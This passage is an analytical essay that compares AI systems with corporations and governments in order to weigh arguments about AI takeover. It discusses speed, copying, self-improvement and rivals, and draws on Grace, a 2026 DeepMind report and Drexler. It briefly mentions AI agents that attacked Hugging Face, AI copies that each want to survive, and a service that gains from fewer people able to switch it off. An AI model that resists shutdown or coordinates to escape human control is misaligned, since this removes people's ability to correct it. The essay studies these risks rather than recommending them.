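Neither label explains why it matters that corporations consist of people, which is Grace's question. It matters partly because employees can refuse orders and courts can jail managers. People who reject the comparison also point to differences in ability, some much better supported than others.

### Speed

A company can do a lot of work at once, but it can't react faster than the people in it. Suppose a project would take one person 100 weeks, and 10 of those weeks are spent on steps that each depend on the one before. Ninety people could do the other 90 weeks' work in one week, so the project would take 11 weeks. Even a million people couldn't finish it in less than 10. An AI system that worked ten times as fast as a person could do the dependent steps in one week.

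AI systems already read and write much faster than people, so this difference is partly established. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, notes that current language models can take in several books in seconds. It also cites a case in which AI converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

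It is less clear how much faster whole projects would become. A drug trial that follows patients for two years takes two years, however quickly the researchers think. Grace describes a possible future in which science speeds up enormously in fields where thinking was the main constraint, but not in fields like medicine.

Companies can also act at machine speed by using computers. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. The software wasn't intelligent, but the staff couldn't work out what was wrong in time. Human organizations act slowly, which gives other people a chance to stop them, but some companies have already given up that slowness by letting software act for them.

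### Copying and communication

A company that needs another experienced engineer has to hire one or wait years while somebody learns the job. A developer can copy an AI system exactly, including whatever it has in memory, and can pause a copy and restart it later. Copying is already possible, but any estimate of how many copies people will be able to afford is a forecast.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gets about 1.5 times better for its price, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and algorithms improve enough to need only a third as much computing for the same result. Together, these increase effective computing power roughly tenfold a year. If that continued for ten years, people could run ten billion copies of a current model for every one they can run now.

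The researchers also make a more cautious estimate that leaves out growth in spending. If the cost of running a given AI workload fell fourfold each year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They warn that these trends could slow, and that more advanced systems may need much more computing power.

Many copies of an AI system are most dangerous if they all work together, but it is also partly an assumption that they would. Arbel and colleagues point out that copies of one model can have very different goals if their users give them different instructions. Even copies with the same instructions can conflict, for example if each wants to be the one that survives. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did cooperate closely, but many of them shared an aim.

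People in a company pass on what they know by talking and writing, and a lot gets lost. Copies of an AI model can share experience more directly. Training makes small numerical adjustments to a model, and developers already average the adjustments from many machines, so each copy learns from the data the others processed. Once deployed, though, agents mostly communicate in text, much as human colleagues do.

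Genewein and colleagues mention two reasons why better communication may help less than it seems. The first is that learning to make decisions sometimes takes more than someone else's experience. The second comes from the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep models of the world because they can exchange so little information. Machines that can send each other everything may have less need to work out what matters.

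### Self-improvement

A company can train its staff and reorganize its departments, but it can't redesign anyone's brain. AI systems can help design better AI systems, and if each improvement makes the next one come sooner, progress could become faster than exponential.

Suppose the ability of AI systems doubled in a year, then in six months, then in three, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, ability would double infinitely many times within two years. Nothing physical can grow like this for long. Genewein and colleagues expect limits to slow growth well before that point, bending it into an S-shaped curve.

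Present systems support the first part of the story. The researchers cite an AI system that has found faster ways to multiply matrices, a calculation that AI models do constantly, and has improved computer chip circuits. But they write that the automation of AI research has only just begun and that nobody knows when the limits will start to matter. Grace adds that a feedback loop can be slow. Technology has long helped people invent better technology without producing an explosion. Rapid, runaway self-improvement is therefore still an assumption.

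### Can a company be cleverer than its cleverest employee?

Companies do much better than individuals when they can divide a task into parts. Boeing and Airbus can design a modern airliner, which no single engineer could do. Dividing the work helps much less when somebody has to see the whole problem at once. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves over the internet. Kasparov won after a hard-fought game that lasted four months.

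A group can also ask everyone for a plan and use the best one. Suppose the plans score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds score between 90 and 110.

| People who suggest a plan | Average score of the best plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 115 |
| 100 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 132 |
| 1,000,000 | 149 |

The best plan improves more and more slowly as the group grows, and these figures overstate the gain because colleagues tend to have similar ideas. An organization also can't come up with a plan that none of its members could think of, and the people in charge have to recognize the best plan when someone proposes it. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators first took for a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. A committee of Go players would probably have rejected that move if a junior employee had suggested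 it.

This is a good argument about what an organization can think of in an afternoon, but it is weaker over longer periods, because people build on each other's ideas. Grace compares a Stone Age genius, who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average modern American, who can order drinks from across the world. The American can do this because they have inherited the discoveries of millions of people, most of which the genius could never have made alone.

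Companies can also get ideas from machines. No employee of the company DeepMind could have beaten Lee Sedol at Go without AlphaGo. Checking an idea is also sometimes much easier than having it. Genewein and colleagues cite hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI produced in one batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. A company could rely on such a proof even if none of its employees could have found it.

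Machines have clearly surpassed the best humans at chess and Go, and the systems of 2026 support a similar claim about parts of mathematics. It is still an assumption that they would be equally superior in business, politics or war. An AI system can't practice by rerunning real elections, the way a Go program can practice by playing millions of games against itself.

Intelligence may also matter less in such contests than people expect. Grace remarks that Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, and the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann didn't make most of that work unnecessary when he joined. We shouldn't expect an AI system somewhat smarter than one person to match a project of that size, though a hundred thousand copies of it might.

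Power also depends on money, allies and legal rights. Here corporations have the advantage, since what AI systems earn goes to their owners.

### Rivals

A large company usually has competitors of similar size and always has to deal with a stronger government. An AI system with no equals wouldn't need to bargain with anyone. No such system exists today, because several companies train models of roughly similar ability, so this difference is an assumption about the future.

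The danger could become real if one developer got far enough ahead. Suppose a company has a three-month lead when its AI systems begin to speed up its research tenfold. By the time a rival reaches the same point, the leader has made thirty months of progress at its old pace. But the rival might be able to speed up sooner by copying the leader's methods, stealing its model or hiring its staff.

Rivals also protect people only if they don't join forces. People find it hard to plot together in secret. An officer who plans a coup has to recruit others, any of whom might report him. Copies of one AI model may find it easier to predict each other's actions, so several AI systems of equal strength might restrain each other less than several armies would, but nobody knows yet.

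### Could either become stronger than humanity?

A common reply to Grace is that corporations have never had a way to become stronger than the rest of humanity, while AI systems might. Walmart, the largest private employer, employs about 2.1 million people, or one in every 4,000 people in the world. They would be more dangerous if they all worked towards one aim, but they have lives of their own, and it takes a lot of management just to keep the shops open. AI developers have reasons to keep making more capable systems, because people want cures that human researchers haven't found and want to defeat competitors who also have AI. Even if the first systems slightly smarter than humans are harmless, on this view later ones won't be.

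The reply adds the kind of premise that Grace asked for. Her argument was about systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Genewein and colleagues use "superintelligence" for a much stronger system, one that would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so at least ten times as fast. They chose this standard so that even large corporations would not meet it. If anyone builds such a system, we will be able to infer very little about it from humanity's survival of Standard Oil.

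The premise still needs support, because the strength needed to overpower humanity isn't fixed. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the emperor of the Incas, and they later conquered his empire with the help of local allies. A modern force of the same size would be far better armed, but it couldn't conquer modern Peru, which has modern weapons too. Similarly, an AI system that could have taken over the world of 2022 might fail in a later world defended by other AI systems, if those systems were reliable and people had them in time.

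### What if we compare AI with governments?

Governments may also be a better comparison than corporations. To judge how dangerous powerful systems are, we should look at the most powerful ones, and the governments of the United States and China have far more power than any company.

The record of governments is much worse. The Second World War killed more than 60 million people. A famine caused largely by the Chinese government's policies killed tens of millions around 1960. By the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had over 60,000 nuclear warheads between them. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and reported it as one. A less sceptical officer, or an automatic system, might have passed on the warning as genuine.

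Companies may look harmless by comparison partly because governments won't let them have such weapons. The East India Company was allowed an army, and it conquered much of India.

The record of governments makes it harder to say that humanity has coped well with organizations, but it supports the standard argument about AI less well than it might seem to. No government has come close to disempowering humanity permanently. Neither side wanted a nuclear war in 1983, so such a war would have been a different kind of disaster from a successful bid for power. Organizations can apparently bring the world close to catastrophe without planning to take it over.

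### Drexler's opposite lesson

The engineer Eric Drexler thought organizations were a reason to worry less about a single powerful AI agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observed that organizations already have abilities beyond those of any individual, with each member knowing and doing a small part of the work. He expected advanced AI to develop similarly, as a large collection of services. One service might translate, another might design aircraft, and others might coordinate them or develop new ones. Together they could do everything people expect of a superintelligence, but none would need a goal beyond its own task.

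Drexler's main example is translation. A program would translate better with extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology. But its task ends once it has produced the text, so it has no reason to use this knowledge for anything else. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Drexler infers that a highly intelligent system can have a small, short-term goal, which gives it little reason to gather resources or resist shutdown.

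He also denies that a group of rational AI systems must amount to a single rational agent. A customer of several AI services can ask one to criticize another's work or can switch to a competitor. If we treat the services as a single agent, we overlook these ways of controlling them.

Organizations support the first half of Drexler's argument, that great ability can come from many limited parts, but they are an awkward example for the second half. The East India Company and the Tennessee Valley Authority also consisted of people with limited jobs, and both gained a lot of power without a single agent planning it all. Drexler could answer that Robert Clive had ambitions and a translation program doesn't. But a service can need more resources to do its job, as a coastguard chief needs ships. A service that had to keep a computer network running at all times would do better with spare servers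 and fewer people who could switch it off.

Drexler concedes that people could combine services into a dangerous agent, and that harmful agent-like behaviour might emerge without anyone intending it. Customers may want agents anyway. Someone who mainly wants to get rich might prefer a system that independently looks for ways to make money over a set of services he has to direct.

Developments since 2019 have supported his view only in part. He found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalize across all of human knowledge, but a single language model can now translate, write programs and answer questions about chemistry and law. People do mostly use these models for limited tasks, as he expected, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face also had limited tasks.

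Genewein and colleagues think a superintelligence might itself consist of millions of copies. The copies could be nearly identical and constantly share what they learn, which would make them more unified than any human organization. Or they could be very different specialists that trade with each other, which would be more like the economy Drexler had in mind.

### Which inferences survive

Our experience with corporations doesn't show that AI systems will be harmless. The record is short even as evidence about corporations, since the great trading companies appeared only about 400 years ago. If there had been a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a corporation would cause a global catastrophe, humanity would still have had about a 67 percent chance of avoiding one so far. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of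 avoiding one until 2026 would have been about 46 percent. And if either risk had led to human extinction, nobody would be alive to record it.

Nor do corporations show that AI systems will be catastrophic, since none of them has disempowered humanity.

Grace is still right to ask for the missing premise. Runaway self-improvement, superhuman skill at real-world strategy and a lead that no rival can close would most clearly separate AI systems from corporations, but all three are still assumptions. There is much better support for AI systems' advantages in speed and copying. These advantages don't make a takeover likely by themselves, but they would make it easier to run a powerful organization without people who, like Petrov, might use their own judgment to prevent a disaster.
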